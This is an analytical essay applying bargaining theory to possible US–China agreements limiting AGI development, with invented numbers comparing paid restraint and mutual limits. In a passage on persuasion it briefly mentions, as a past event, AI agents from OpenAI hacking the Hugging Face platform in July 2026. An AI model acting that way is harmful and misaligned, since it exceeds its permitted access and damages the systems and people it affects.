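# Bargaining over AI limits between rivals who value AGI differently

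## The question and the bargaining terms it uses

Proposals to limit the most advanced artificial intelligence usually start with the United States and China, because companies in those two countries build most of the strongest systems. The two governments may want different things from the technology. If one prizes artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine as capable as a person in all areas, and the other cares little about it, they would have very different things to lose in a negotiation. Bargaining theory, the part of economics that studies when two parties can strike a deal and on what terms, can help determine whether that difference makes limits easier or harder to agree on.

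*How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) sets out a chain of reasoning common among people who worry about AI safety: the United States must slow down, it cannot slow down unless China does, China will not, and so the United States cannot. The third step treats China's refusal as fixed. In most negotiations, a party that refuses will agree if offered enough in return, and a party that places little value on what it is refusing to give up should accept less.

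Many analysts say that American laboratories and strategists aim at AGI while Beijing stresses applications. Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, writes that the United States tends to define the competition as a race to AGI, though he doubts that this is the only way to define it. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chinese developers compete on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China was not racing towards AGI at all, and that this left more room for cooperation than Washington supposed. Thompson consulted a dozen specialists in September 2026 and found that certainty about China's priorities was weakening, partly because a leaked transcript showed the founder of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek set on building AGI.

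### AGI, frontier AI and restraint

AGI is an AI system that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, though according to *Pathways to AGI* (2026) there is no agreed definition. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. According to press reports cited in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), OpenAI also signed a contract with Microsoft under which AGI arrives only when OpenAI's systems can generate at least $100 billion in profits. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) draws on psychology and defines AGI as matching the cognitive range and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides that range into ten domains, such as memory and reasoning, and gives GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, a score of 57%. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Artificial General Intelligence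 Race and International Security* that most definitions describe a system that handles a general range of tasks, at or above human level, with some autonomy.

The definition of AGI matters once governments start to bargain, because two governments could both say they have no interest in AGI while meaning different systems. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has suggested that some commercial models already amount to a kind of AGI, while anyone who defines AGI by $100 billion in profits will think it is still to come.

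Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) distinguishes three levels of AI. Weak AGI works at the level of an average person, full AGI does roughly all human intellectual tasks on its own at or beyond expert level, and superintelligence outperforms the collective expertise of humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), defines superintelligence more bluntly as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They expect AGI to come first. AGI might automate AI research and so bring superintelligence sooner, so their draft halts development before AGI that could do this exists. A state that fears only superintelligence may therefore still ask its rival to give up AGI.

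Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems existing or in development at a given time, so the boundary moves as the technology advances. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a report whose two leaders work in Beijing and Cambridge, defines the frontier by capability and deliberately sets no threshold of computing power. California's Senate Bill 53 counts a model as frontier if its training took more than 10^26 operations, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). Scher and colleagues would prohibit new training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold.

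Who is bound by a limit on training compute depends on where the threshold is set. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. The draft treaty would have forbidden it, but a ban at California's threshold would have allowed it, because the model used far less compute than that. A limit on "the frontier" with no number attached binds whichever country is in the lead, while a country that is behind can keep catching up for a while without breaking it.

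Restraint means holding back from building more capable frontier AI, by choice or under an agreement. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would still let people use today's systems and let developers build specialised ones such as self-driving cars. It would require approval and monitoring for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, and would stop research that makes general models more capable. A government that wants AI mainly for factories and clinics would still get much of what it wants, but it would lose whatever the next generation of general models might have added.

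### Three forms of restraint

A state can limit its own AI development whatever its rival does. Unilateral restraint needs no negotiation, but it may not achieve much. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. According to Rapley's *America and China are stuck in different AI races* (2026), Chinese authorities think the United States is welcome to slow its own systems but do not intend to slow theirs. Signatories of a 2026 statement, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, said that every company and every country faces pressure not to slow down alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

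Paid restraint is a deal in which one side holds back in return for something other than the rival's restraint. The payment is a transfer, meaning anything of value that one party gives the other to secure its agreement. It could be money, access to advanced chips, or a concession in an unrelated trade dispute. Scher and colleagues propose security and access to AI infrastructure as inducements for reluctant countries. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, considers technology-sharing as a way to dissuade a rival from attacking an AGI project, and it could in principle also induce restraint. Unlike an arms-control treaty, paid restraint does not require the side making the transfer to stop building anything itself.

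In a swap of limits, each side offers only its own restraint in return for the other's. Most current proposals look like this. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) counts Anthropic's June 2026 call for a globally coordinated pause mechanism among the signs of a growing appetite for a slowdown. The prisoner's dilemma in the title is a situation in which all the parties would be better off if everyone held back, yet each does better by pressing on, whatever the others do. On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want laboratories to agree on those limits and to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI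 can get* (2026). These are offers between companies, but a treaty between governments could take the same form.

Negotiators can combine these forms. Both states could accept limits, and one could also receive a transfer to compensate for giving up more or gaining less. Paid restraint and swaps are still worth distinguishing, because a state can have good reason to accept one and none to accept the other.

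### What a piano sale shows about bargaining

Suppose Ana owns a piano she no longer plays. A dealer will buy it for $400. Ben wants a piano, and a shop will sell him one just as good for $700.

The no-deal outcome is what each of them expects if they fail to agree. For Ana it is the dealer's $400, and for Ben it is paying the shop $700. Negotiation teachers call this the best alternative to a negotiated agreement, or BATNA. It matters from the start of talks, since Ana uses the dealer's offer to decide which of Ben's offers to turn down. Sebenius, in *BATNAs in Negotiation*, corrects the common misreading of a BATNA as a last resort that matters only when talks break down.

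The no-deal outcomes set Ana's lowest acceptable price at $400 and the highest price Ben will pay at $700. Any price between these leaves both better off than no deal, and this span is the bargaining range. Rowe adds in *More Terms in Negotiation* that a range can be negative. If the dealer had offered Ana $800, no price would suit both, and they would not settle unless one of them changed their limit.

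A range makes a deal possible but doesn't determine how Ana and Ben divide the gain. Together they gain $300 from trading, whatever the price. At $420 Ben gets nearly all of it, and at $680 Ana does. The split depends on factors outside the range, such as which of them can more easily wait and what each knows about the other's alternatives. So a low floor does not guarantee a low price. Ana would accept $400 for the piano, but she may well hold out for $650 if she has seen the shop's price.

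In a deal for paid restraint, the seller is the state that holds back and the buyer is its rival. The seller's lowest acceptable price is its cost of restraint, meaning what it expects to lose by holding back. The most the buyer will pay is its gain from the seller's restraint. In a swap, each state sells its own restraint and buys the other's, and it accepts only if what it gets is worth more to it than what it gives up.

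### The notation

Four quantities are enough to define these prices. Each state has its own set, which reflects what that state believes and wants, whether or not it is right.

A state assigns some probability to AGI arriving and mattering. It also places some value on being free to build AGI itself if AGI does turn out to matter. This value is net of the state's fears about its own AGI, so a government that expects prosperity from AGI but fears losing control of it gives the freedom to build a lower value. The state also expects some harm if its rival builds AGI, which may come from the rival's new power or from an accident in the rival's laboratories that spreads across the border. Finally, an agreement has a fixed cost, which the state bears whether or not AGI ever arrives. Scher and colleagues concede several such costs in their own proposal, including the risk that inspections expose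 sensitive information and the burden on industry and financial markets.

In symbols, the probability is p, the value of being free to build is V, the harm from the rival's building is H, and the fixed cost is k. Then:

- cost of restraint = pV + k
- gain from the rival's restraint = pH

Multiplying by p gives an expected value, just as a one-in-ten chance of winning $500 is worth $50 on average. V, H and k must be in the same unit to be comparable, and the natural choice is what the state would pay to have the good or avoid the bad. In the two formulas, p multiplies V and H but not k, so a state that comes to think AGI less likely will put a lower figure on its own freedom to build and on the danger from its rival, while the inspectors will cost as much as before.

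The notation is crude, and three of its omissions could change an answer. One is attitude to risk. The formula pH treats a small chance of ruin as equivalent to a modest but guaranteed loss if the average loss is the same, but a government that dreads ruin would give up more than pH to avoid it. Differences in risk tolerance can also make trades possible by themselves. For example, Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes a hypothetical trade in which people who tolerate risk well insure the wealth of people who do not.

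The model also leaves out domestic politics, since it gives each state a single V, although companies and ministries want different things. The analyst Kyle Chan, who describes several AI races running at once, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk of reaching AGI while Chinese policymakers put more weight on other goals. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write that AI companies in the United States cite the race with China when they lobby against regulation. A bargain that leaves a country better off in the model could still fail because it ruins a politically influential firm.

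These terms also leave out third countries. If the United States and China both stopped and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, Scher and colleagues expect that the next closest developer would catch up, probably within a couple of years. A state that bargains for its rival to stop may then get only a delay, which is worth less than the full H.

### The claim and the objection

The claim is that a state that places little value on AGI has a small pV, so it gives up little more than k by holding back. A rival that fears what such a state might build can therefore secure its restraint with a small transfer, one slightly larger than what the state gives up.

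The objection is that a state indifferent to AGI is likely to have a small pH too, because its reasons for seeing AGI as remote or unimportant in its own hands mostly apply to AGI in its rival's hands. Such a state gains little when its rival holds back, so it has little reason to seek mutual limits.

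## Why unequal valuations can make restraint cheap to buy

Ana and Ben could trade because the piano was worth more to him than to her. If they had valued it equally, there would have been no gain to share. The claim that a state with little interest in AGI should sell its restraint cheaply rests on the same reasoning. Economists and negotiation scholars worked it out decades before the debate about AI.

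### How differences create gains

Lax and Sebenius (2002), in *Dealcrafting*, advise negotiators to look for complementary differences as well as the common ground they usually seek, because such differences let each side give up what it cares about less to get what it cares about more. They give the example of Egypt and Israel negotiating over the Sinai in a text adapted from their 2006 book *3-D Negotiation*. The two governments could not agree on where to draw the boundary. But Israel cared more about security and Egypt more about sovereignty, so they settled on a demilitarised zone under the Egyptian flag.

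Egypt and Israel had different priorities, but two sides can also trade because they have different forecasts. Lax and Sebenius describe an entrepreneur who expects her company to grow quickly and a buyer who doubts it. They cannot agree on a price, so the buyer pays a fixed sum now and promises more if the company does well. Suppose the extra payment is $10 million, and she puts the chance of earning it at 80% while the buyer puts it at 20%. The promise is then worth $8 million to her and the buyer expects it to cost only $2 million, so both like the deal even though they can't both be right about the odds.

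Differences in patience, like differences in risk tolerance, can also produce gains. A patient party can let an impatient one take most of the early money in return for a larger total later.

The claim that restraint on AGI can be bought cheaply usually relies on the rivals having different forecasts. The same difference can arise between a landowner who doubts there is any oil under a field and a neighbour who is sure there is and fears that drilling would poison the local water. The landowner thinks a promise not to drill gives up almost nothing, while the neighbour would pay a lot for it.

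Some deals can benefit both rivals even when they have the same beliefs and tastes. Forethought imagines that the United States and China each have an even chance of becoming dominant, and that the winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. If both governments care about orders of magnitude, so that going from 1 unit to 100 matters as much as going from 100 to 10,000, each would value the gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units. An even split would guarantee each of them 5,000, so both should prefer it. But a government that doesn't expect anyone to become dominant would see little to insure against, so this kind of deal works better when both governments expect dominance than when only one does.

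A difference in valuations can also prevent a deal, if the buyer is the one who values the asset less. Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, works through the sale of a business whose future value is uncertain, with mean μ and variance σ². The business is worth μ − (γs/2)σ² to the owner, where the second term is a deduction for risk and γs measures how much the owner dislikes risk. It is worth μ − (γb/2)σ² to the buyer. If the buyer dislikes risk more than the owner does, the buyer's deduction is larger and no price suits both. Sebenius's remedy is to have n identical buyers split the business evenly, which reduces their combined deduction to (γb/2n)σ². If each buyer dislikes risk twice as much as the owner, three buyers are enough to create a range of prices that suits both sides.

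Two parties who value something differently gain from trading it only if it moves from the one who values it less to the one who values it more. For AGI, this means the sceptic has to be the one selling restraint.

### Paying with a concession on another issue

The sceptic also has to want something that the believer can give. If the two governments discuss only AI, the believer may have nothing the sceptic wants, since the believer's restraint is worth little to a state that doesn't fear its rival's AGI. The believer can then offer something from outside AI, such as lower tariffs. Scholars of international negotiation call this issue linkage.

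Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, used the economic theory of exchange to describe how countries can link issues to complete more deals that benefit both sides. A country that loses on one issue can accept the package if it gains enough on another. Linkage is also known as a form of pressure, and Tollison and Willett observed that in most of the well-known cases of their day, countries were trying to extend their power in one area into another.

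According to Sebenius, negotiators should treat the list of issues as something they can choose. Adding an issue can create or widen a bargaining range, but it can also shrink or destroy one. For example, a government that would have accepted limits on AI in return for tariff cuts may refuse once the package also covers a territorial dispute.

Linkage also adds transaction costs to negotiations. Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, trace linkage to pioneering work by Tollison and Willett and by Sebenius, which emphasised these costs. A deal that covers both AI and trade needs the consent of more ministries and gives more lobbies a reason to object. In the notation used here, linkage makes a transfer possible but raises k, the fixed cost of an agreement.

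### What pollution treaties add

Environmental economists have studied a similar problem. Pollution crosses borders, and no world government can force countries to cut it, so any agreement has to be voluntary. In *International cooperation for sale* (2001), Scott Barrett modelled two types of country, with each country either polluting or abating. He found that if the two types differ strongly, an agreement with side payments sustains far more cooperation than one without them.

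Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge explain Barrett's reasoning in *Can International Environmental Cooperation Be Bought?* (2008). When countries are strongly asymmetric, some would never sign an agreement without payment. The others therefore have no reason to wait for these countries to join for free, and payments bring in countries that would otherwise have stayed out.

Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge built a more general model. Countries first decide whether to join an agreement. They then choose how much to emit, anywhere from nothing to their usual level, and members can pay one another. If all the countries are alike, at most three of them sign. The model then lets the countries differ in one respect at a time:

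- **Different costs of cutting emissions.** A high-cost country can pay a low-cost one to join, but payments buy very little cooperation overall. As more countries sign, the low-cost members have more reason to leave and enjoy everyone else's cuts, and the money available to keep them in does not grow to match.
- **Different harm from pollution.** Payments buy more cooperation as the difference grows, and an agreement with many members can hold together. One or two badly harmed countries do all the buying.

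The cost of cutting emissions corresponds to what a state gives up by holding back on AGI, and the harm from pollution corresponds to what it gains from its rival's restraint. In the model, large agreements depended on a buyer that expected a lot of harm. This is a concern for the claim about AGI, which relies mainly on the seller giving up little. The concern is smaller when there are only two states, because a single seller has no other sellers to free-ride on, but it would return if the buyer also had to pay third countries to hold back.

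The prospect of payment can discourage restraint. Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge describe a 1997 model by Hoel and Schneider in which the hope of a transfer reduces a country's incentive to join an environmental agreement. They think this result depends heavily on an assumption about non-environmental costs. Still, a state that might have held back from AGI for its own reasons could decide to wait for an offer.

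### The argument applied to AI

No published work appears to make the whole argument about AI, so the argument has to combine bargaining theory with remarks by several writers that China has little to lose. In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke call China's stance "an opportunity the U.S. should be taking advantage of", but they do not discuss what China might want in return.

Patrick Dugan, an independent AI researcher, comes closer in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Trump Can Totally Reshape AI Race During China Visit. Here’s How*. He writes that China's leaders "do not desire superintelligence, they fear they need it to compete", and suggests that President Trump offer them a deal combining a safety pledge on self-improving AI with terms on Taiwan exports and the geopolitical balance, an example of issue linkage. A commentary in the South China Morning Post proposes a treaty under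 which the two countries would govern computing power on equal terms. The treaty would replace US hardware controls on China, so China would get a concession along with the limits.

With the gaps filled in, the argument runs as follows:

1. One state puts a low value on building AGI.
2. Its cost of restraint is therefore low.
3. Its rival values that restraint highly.
4. The rival has something it can transfer.
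5. So a bargaining range exists.

### An illustration with numbers

Invented numbers can illustrate how large the range could be. Two states, a believer and a sceptic, agree about everything except the probability p that AGI will arrive and matter. Both put the value of being free to build at V = 100, the harm if the rival builds at H = 120, and the fixed cost of an agreement at k = 3. The believer puts p at 0.5 and the sceptic puts it at 0.02.

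Suppose the believer offers to pay the sceptic to hold back, and keeps its own freedom to build. The sceptic works out the lowest price it could accept:

- expected value of its freedom to build: 0.02 × 100 = 2
- fixed cost of the agreement: 3
- cost of restraint: 2 + 3 = 5

The believer works out the most it could pay:

- gain from the sceptic's restraint: 0.5 × 120 = 60
- its own fixed cost, since it also has to negotiate and help run the inspections: 3
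- highest price: 60 − 3 = 57

Any price between 5 and 57 leaves both states better off by their own estimates, for a combined gain of 52. The fixed cost makes up more than half of the lowest price the sceptic would accept.

The result looks very different if the states swap roles or share the same beliefs:

| Seller of restraint | Buyer | Seller's lowest price | Buyer's highest price | Width of range |
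|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | Believer | 5 | 57 | 52 |
| Believer | Believer | 53 | 57 | 4 |
| Sceptic | Sceptic | 5 | −0.6 | none |
| Believer | Sceptic | 53 | −0.6 | none |

The negative price means that a sceptical buyer wouldn't accept the seller's restraint even for free, because the gain of 2.4 is smaller than the fixed cost of 3. Two believers can barely make a deal, and only because the illustration sets H above V. If H were also 100, a believer would pay at most 47 for restraint that another believer would not sell for less than 53. A deal would then require the buyer's p to exceed the seller's by more than six percentage points. So when states fear a rival's AGI about as much as they value the freedom to build their own, paid restraint is possible only if their beliefs differ.

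With the original values, the bargaining range between the sceptic and the believer closes once the fixed cost k reaches 29 for each of them. That leaves plenty of room for inspections and the extra trouble of linking issues, but a government worried about spies among the inspectors could judge k to be very high.

One way to lower the fixed cost is to delay it. The treaty proposed in the South China Morning Post would limit development only if models came too close to being able to cause global threats, so countries could sign it without agreeing on when that might happen. If the whole fixed cost were also delayed until then, the sceptic would multiply it by 0.02 along with everything else, and the sceptic's lowest price would fall from 5 to about 2. Some monitoring would have to start earlier, though, or nobody would know when the limits should take effect.

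As with the piano, the price could fall anywhere in the range. If the two states split the gain evenly, the believer pays 31, more than six times the sceptic's minimum of 5. That is still well below the 57 the believer would have paid, but it isn't cheap in the sense the claim suggests. To buy at close to 5, the believer would probably have to hide how worried it is. That would be hard for the United States, where companies and think tanks warn publicly about losing the race to China.

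### Objections to each premise

**One state puts a low value on building AGI.** Chan (2026), in *Does China care about AGI?*, notes that China's 2017 plan for AI mentions AGI only once, in passing, whatever the country's laboratories say about their own aims. In *An anon asks the question*, a ChinaTalk dialogue on the same dispute, one speaker points out that China's leaders have been committed to AI for at least a decade, and the other replies that this isn't the same as racing towards AGI. A government could also put a low value on building AGI because it thinks AGI is far off or because it fears losing control of it. These two reasons would have different consequences for a negotiation (see "What it can mean not to value AGI" and "Applying the argument to the United States and China").

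A state that sees little value in AGI therefore gives up little by not pursuing it. But holding back could also mean giving up other uses of AI that the state does want. LawAI argues that disarmament is harder for AI than for nuclear weapons, because a country that makes fewer weapons can use the resources for something else, while AI offers no such simple trade-off between military and civilian goods. A deal that covers only superintelligence would reduce this problem. RealClearWire's *The AI Deal of the Century* (2025) recommends such a deal, which would leave countries free to compete in areas such as drug discovery and drones.

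A state may also not want to be first but still want to be a close second. Chan quotes Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, who argues that Chinese teams can rapidly replicate a technology once someone else has shown that it works. A state that promised restraint would give up that option. And if Dugan is right that Beijing fears it needs superintelligence to compete, paid restraint is a poor offer, because it leaves the United States free to build. In the illustration, a seller with p = 0.3 would want at least 33. A deal would still be possible, but the believer would have to pay far more than 5 (see "What it can mean not to value AGI").

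**Its rival values that restraint highly.** The United States has some reason to, because a pause of its own would achieve little if Chinese companies soon caught up. However, the buyer would be a government, and Dugan thinks that neither the White House nor the Politburo believes in superintelligence the way AI company chiefs do. If so, the two governments are in the third row of the table, and there is nothing to trade (see "Applying the argument to the United States and China").

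A believer might also refuse to pay because it expects the sceptic to hold back anyway. A state that sees little point in AGI may have no plans to build it, in which case the payment changes nothing (see "What a promise is worth from a state that is not racing"). Paying a country to stop polluting is less likely to have this problem, because polluting usually saves the country money and it will continue unless someone gives it a reason to stop.

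**The rival has something it can transfer.** *Side Payments in World Politics* points out that side payments work only if they are credible, which requires binding agreements, and that it is unclear what makes an agreement between states binding. If the believer pays everything in advance, the sceptic can take the money and start building, but if payment comes at the end, the sceptic has to trust the believer to pay.

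The believer may also dislike making its rival richer. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* argues that the two countries share an interest in human survival but diverge over relative gains and the distribution of power. Suppose the believer counts each unit the sceptic receives as an additional loss of one unit to itself. A payment of 5 then costs it 10, and the most it will pay drops from 57 to 28.5. This rivalry makes a deal less attractive but still possible, because a wide range of acceptable payments remains. A transfer of advanced chips could be worse, because it might help the sceptic build the systems it had promised not to build (see "What past agreements show about unequal valuations" and "Applying the argument to the United States and China").

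**So a bargaining range exists.** This follows if the four premises hold and the fixed costs are small enough. But in the illustration, nearly all the gain comes from a disagreement about the odds of AGI, which arguments or events could end. If the believer persuaded the sceptic that AGI was as likely as not, the lowest price the sceptic would accept would rise from 5 to 53. A government that hopes to buy restraint cheaply therefore has a reason to withhold its evidence about AGI, even if it also wants its rival to take the dangers seriously (see "When the gains rest on a disagreement about facts").

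## Why indifference also weakens the case for mutual limits

In the illustration, the believer paid the sceptic to hold back and went on building. Under most real proposals, both countries would hold back. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, the team behind the AI 2027 scenario, released a prominent one called Plan A. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as, at its most basic, an arms control deal. The United States and China would regulate frontier AI jointly, so that each could take its time over safety without worrying that the other was racing ahead. Each country would get relief from that worry in return for slowing down, so a government that was never worried about its rival's AGI would get very little.

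The objection has four steps:

1. In a swap of limits, a state receives nothing except its rival's restraint.
2. If a state's own restraint is cheap because it doubts that AGI will arrive or matter, the same doubt makes its rival's restraint worth little to it.
3. Every agreement has fixed costs, which a state bears whether or not AGI arrives.
4. So a state that is sceptical enough declines the swap.

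The second step is the most open to doubt, since a government can expect little good from AGI and still fear it (see "What it can mean not to value AGI"). The third is hard to dispute. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of how to verify limits on AI, lists what Plan A would require during a pause. Both countries would declare their computing power, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. Developers would train models only in audited clusters, and research would become transparent. A country would have to accept these inspections even if it thought AGI was a fantasy.

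### The condition for accepting a swap

A state that joins a swap gains pH from its rival's restraint and loses pV + k through its own. It should accept if the gain is at least as large as the loss:

pH ≥ pV + k

Subtracting pV from both sides gives the swap condition:

p(H − V) ≥ k

H − V is how much more a state fears its rival's AGI than it values being free to build its own. If H is no larger than V, the left side is zero or negative, and a state with any fixed cost should refuse, however likely it thinks AGI is. If H is larger than V, the state should accept once p reaches k/(H − V). As p approaches zero, the left side shrinks towards zero but k doesn't change, so the condition eventually fails for any positive k.

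With the values in the illustration (V = 100, H = 120, k = 3), a state needs a p of at least 3/20, or 0.15. The believer, at 0.5, is well above that, and the sceptic, at 0.02, is far below:

- believer: 60 − 50 − 3 = 7
- sceptic: 2.4 − 2 − 3 = −2.6

The sceptic refuses even though it would lose more from its rival's AGI than it would gain from its own freedom to build. The difference is only 0.4, which doesn't cover the fixed cost. At the same 2% probability, the sceptic would join if it put the harm much higher, at 250 or more.

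The AI race is often described as a prisoner's dilemma. In such a dilemma, as the political scientist Robert Keohane defines it in *Reciprocity in International Relations* (1986), both players prefer mutual restraint to a race. Here the believer prefers restraint by 7, but the sceptic prefers the race by 2.6, so the description doesn't fit. Better verification often helps players out of a prisoner's dilemma because each can then trust the other to hold back, but here it could raise k and put the sceptic off.

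Friedman makes a related complaint about Plan A in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. He thinks it confuses a shared interest with an incentive-compatible bargain, meaning one that each side has its own reasons to keep. Both states in the illustration have an interest in avoiding harm, since pH is above zero for each, but a swap also requires p(H − V) to be at least k for each.

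The United States and China have made one swap on AI that easily met the condition. In 2024 they agreed that humans, not AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government seems to have wanted to give that decision to a machine, and the agreement set up no inspections. With V and k both close to zero, even a slight fear of the other side's machines was enough to meet the condition. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* calls the agreement sensible but rejects it as a template for AI safety deals, because those would probably constrain China's AI development, which Beijing is far less likely to accept.

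Postponing the fixed cost would make a swap easier to accept, just as it lowered the sceptic's price for paid restraint. If all of k fell due only once AGI was close, each state would multiply it by p, and the condition would become p(H − V − k) ≥ 0. A sceptic could then accept at any level of doubt, and in the illustration it would gain 0.34. But it would refuse again if the two governments had to spend more than about 12% of the fixed cost up front, which leaves very little for monitoring before AGI is close.

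### Paying the sceptic to accept mutual limits

A refusal to swap does not have to end the negotiation. The believer gains 7 from mutual limits and the sceptic loses 2.6, for a joint gain of 4.4. Any transfer from the believer to the sceptic of between 2.6 and 7 would therefore leave both better off than with no deal.

A public refusal to pause does not necessarily rule out a deal that includes a transfer. On September 8, 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier During September AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Center for American Progress. He may be right that China would not pause in exchange for a US pause alone, but it might agree if the deal included a concession on trade.

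There is some reason to expect governments to try this. Mitchell and Keilbach (2001), in *Situation Structure and Institutional Design*, studied the institutions that states create when one country's behaviour harms another. When the harm runs equally both ways, states tend to set up institutions limited to that issue, in which each side complies because the other does. When the harm runs mainly one way, as when an upstream country pollutes a river, they tend to bring in other issues. In the illustration, the harm runs mainly one way by the two states' own estimates, since the believer expects to lose 60 if the sceptic builds and the sceptic expects to lose 2.4 if the believer does.

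A believer could try to persuade the sceptic instead of paying it. Scher and colleagues lean towards persuasion in their draft treaty, expecting other countries to sign once they understand the risks better and treating inducements as an extra. The sceptic would join without payment only if persuasion raised its p from 0.02 to 0.15. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks the United States could do a lot to influence China by honestly showing what it has observed. The Center for American Progress suggests starting with a technical briefing on the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. A believer that wants a swap has good reason to give that briefing, unlike one that hopes to buy restraint cheaply.

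The joint gain of 4.4 is also small enough for ordinary doubts about an agreement to wipe it out. Friedman points out that Plan A's own authors put the chance of the agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at roughly 48%. Suppose the believer and the sceptic both give their deal an even chance of failing before it has prevented anything. That halves what each expects to gain and lose from restraint, but they still have to pay for the inspectors:

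- believer: 30 − 25 − 3 = 2
- sceptic: 1.2 − 1 − 3 = −2.8

The believer would now pay at most 2 to a sceptic that needs at least 2.8, so no transfer can save the deal.

### Why one-sided restraint creates more to share

Paid restraint, in which only the sceptic stops, does much better than mutual limits. The table compares the two, assuming the states split any joint gain evenly.

| Deal | Transfer to sceptic | Believer's net gain | Sceptic's net gain | Joint gain |
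|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual limits, no transfer | 0 | 7 | −2.6 | 4.4 |
| Mutual limits with a transfer | 4.8 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Only the sceptic stops | 31 | 26 | 26 | 52 |

The difference between the two deals comes entirely from the believer's restraint. The believer loses 50 from it and the sceptic gains 2.4, so adding it to the deal reduces the joint gain by 47.6. The difference may be larger, because the table uses the same fixed cost for both deals, although inspecting one country should be cheaper than inspecting two.

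If both states were believers, the swap would be the better deal, because each would gain 7, for a total of 14, against a total of 4 if one paid the other to stop. In general, including the buyer's restraint raises the joint gain only if the seller values that restraint at more than the buyer loses by it. With the believer's p at 0.5, the sceptic's would have to be above about 0.42, which is nearly as high as the believer's. The difference in beliefs that makes restraint cheap to buy therefore also makes mutual limits a poor use of the money. If the two governments cared only about the size of the joint gain, they would agree that the believer should keep building and pay its rival to stop.

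This result is awkward for people who want limits because they think AGI is dangerous whoever builds it. Scher and colleagues regard even a 10% chance of human extinction as unacceptable, and paying one developer to stop does nothing to prevent an accident in the other's laboratories. The deal would not oblige the believer to slow down, although having no rival close behind could allow it to, which is much of what Plan A is meant to achieve. American laboratories also compete fiercely with one another, as the Center for American Progress notes, and a Chinese promise to stop would not end that race.

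The result also depends on the believer wanting AGI for itself. A government that saw the benefits of its own AGI and the danger of losing control of it as almost equal would have a V close to zero. If the believer's V were below 4.8 instead of 100, it would lose less from restraint than the 2.4 that the sceptic would gain, and mutual limits would be the better deal even with a sceptic. A believer would pay for its rival's restraint and insist on staying free to build only if it feared AGI mainly in other hands.

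### Why the sceptic might accept, and why it might refuse

The sceptic has good reasons to accept payment for its own restraint without demanding that the believer stop too. The believer builds AGI if there is no deal, so by the sceptic's estimate, selling its restraint makes its rival no more dangerous. If the sceptic also demanded that the believer stop, the most the believer would pay would fall from 57 to 7. The sceptic could therefore lose up to 50 in payments to gain something it values at 2.4. If the sceptic never planned to build AGI, it gives up almost nothing in return for the payment, though the believer may then ask what it is paying for (see "What a promise is worth from a state that is not racing").

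A government might still refuse because the arrangement would imply that it ranked below its rival. *Reciprocity in International Relations* discusses patrons who give their clients more material goods than they get back. Social exchange theory, which treats relationships as trades of favours, explains this by counting the client's political deference as part of what the patron receives. A state that accepted money to stay out of a technology while its rival pressed ahead could look like such a client. *Exchange and Reciprocity in International Negotiations* describes the exercise of power itself as an exchange of needed resources for compliance.

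Status could enter the calculation as an extra loss that the sceptic suffers only if the terms are unequal. In the illustration, that loss would have to exceed 47.6 before mutual limits became the better deal. This is large compared with the 2 that the sceptic thinks its freedom to build is worth, but doubting AGI doesn't make the loss of status any smaller. The humiliation would be certain and immediate, and a government that thinks AGI is remote could still care a great deal about looking like the junior partner.

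Both sides have reason to worry about precedent. A state that has sold its restraint on one technology may expect its rival to make an offer for the next, perhaps with a threat attached. The buyer has to consider that other states may also ask for payment. Suppose a second sceptical state could build AGI, and that either of them building it would cause the full harm. The believer would still pay no more than 57 in total, so two payments of 31 would be too much. It might prefer to refuse the first request to avoid inviting more.

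Fairness is another obstacle. Before the September talks between the two countries, the state broadcaster China Central Television published a post that many observers read as setting out Chinese conditions. It said that if the United States wanted to talk about rules, it first had to prove that they were "equally effective against its own companies", in the translation quoted by the Center for American Progress. The broadcaster also asked why Washington should expect China to restrict model releases and disclose risks before the United States had investigated its own companies and subjected them to outside audits. A deal that stopped Chinese laboratories but left American ones free to build would not meet that condition, whatever the payment.

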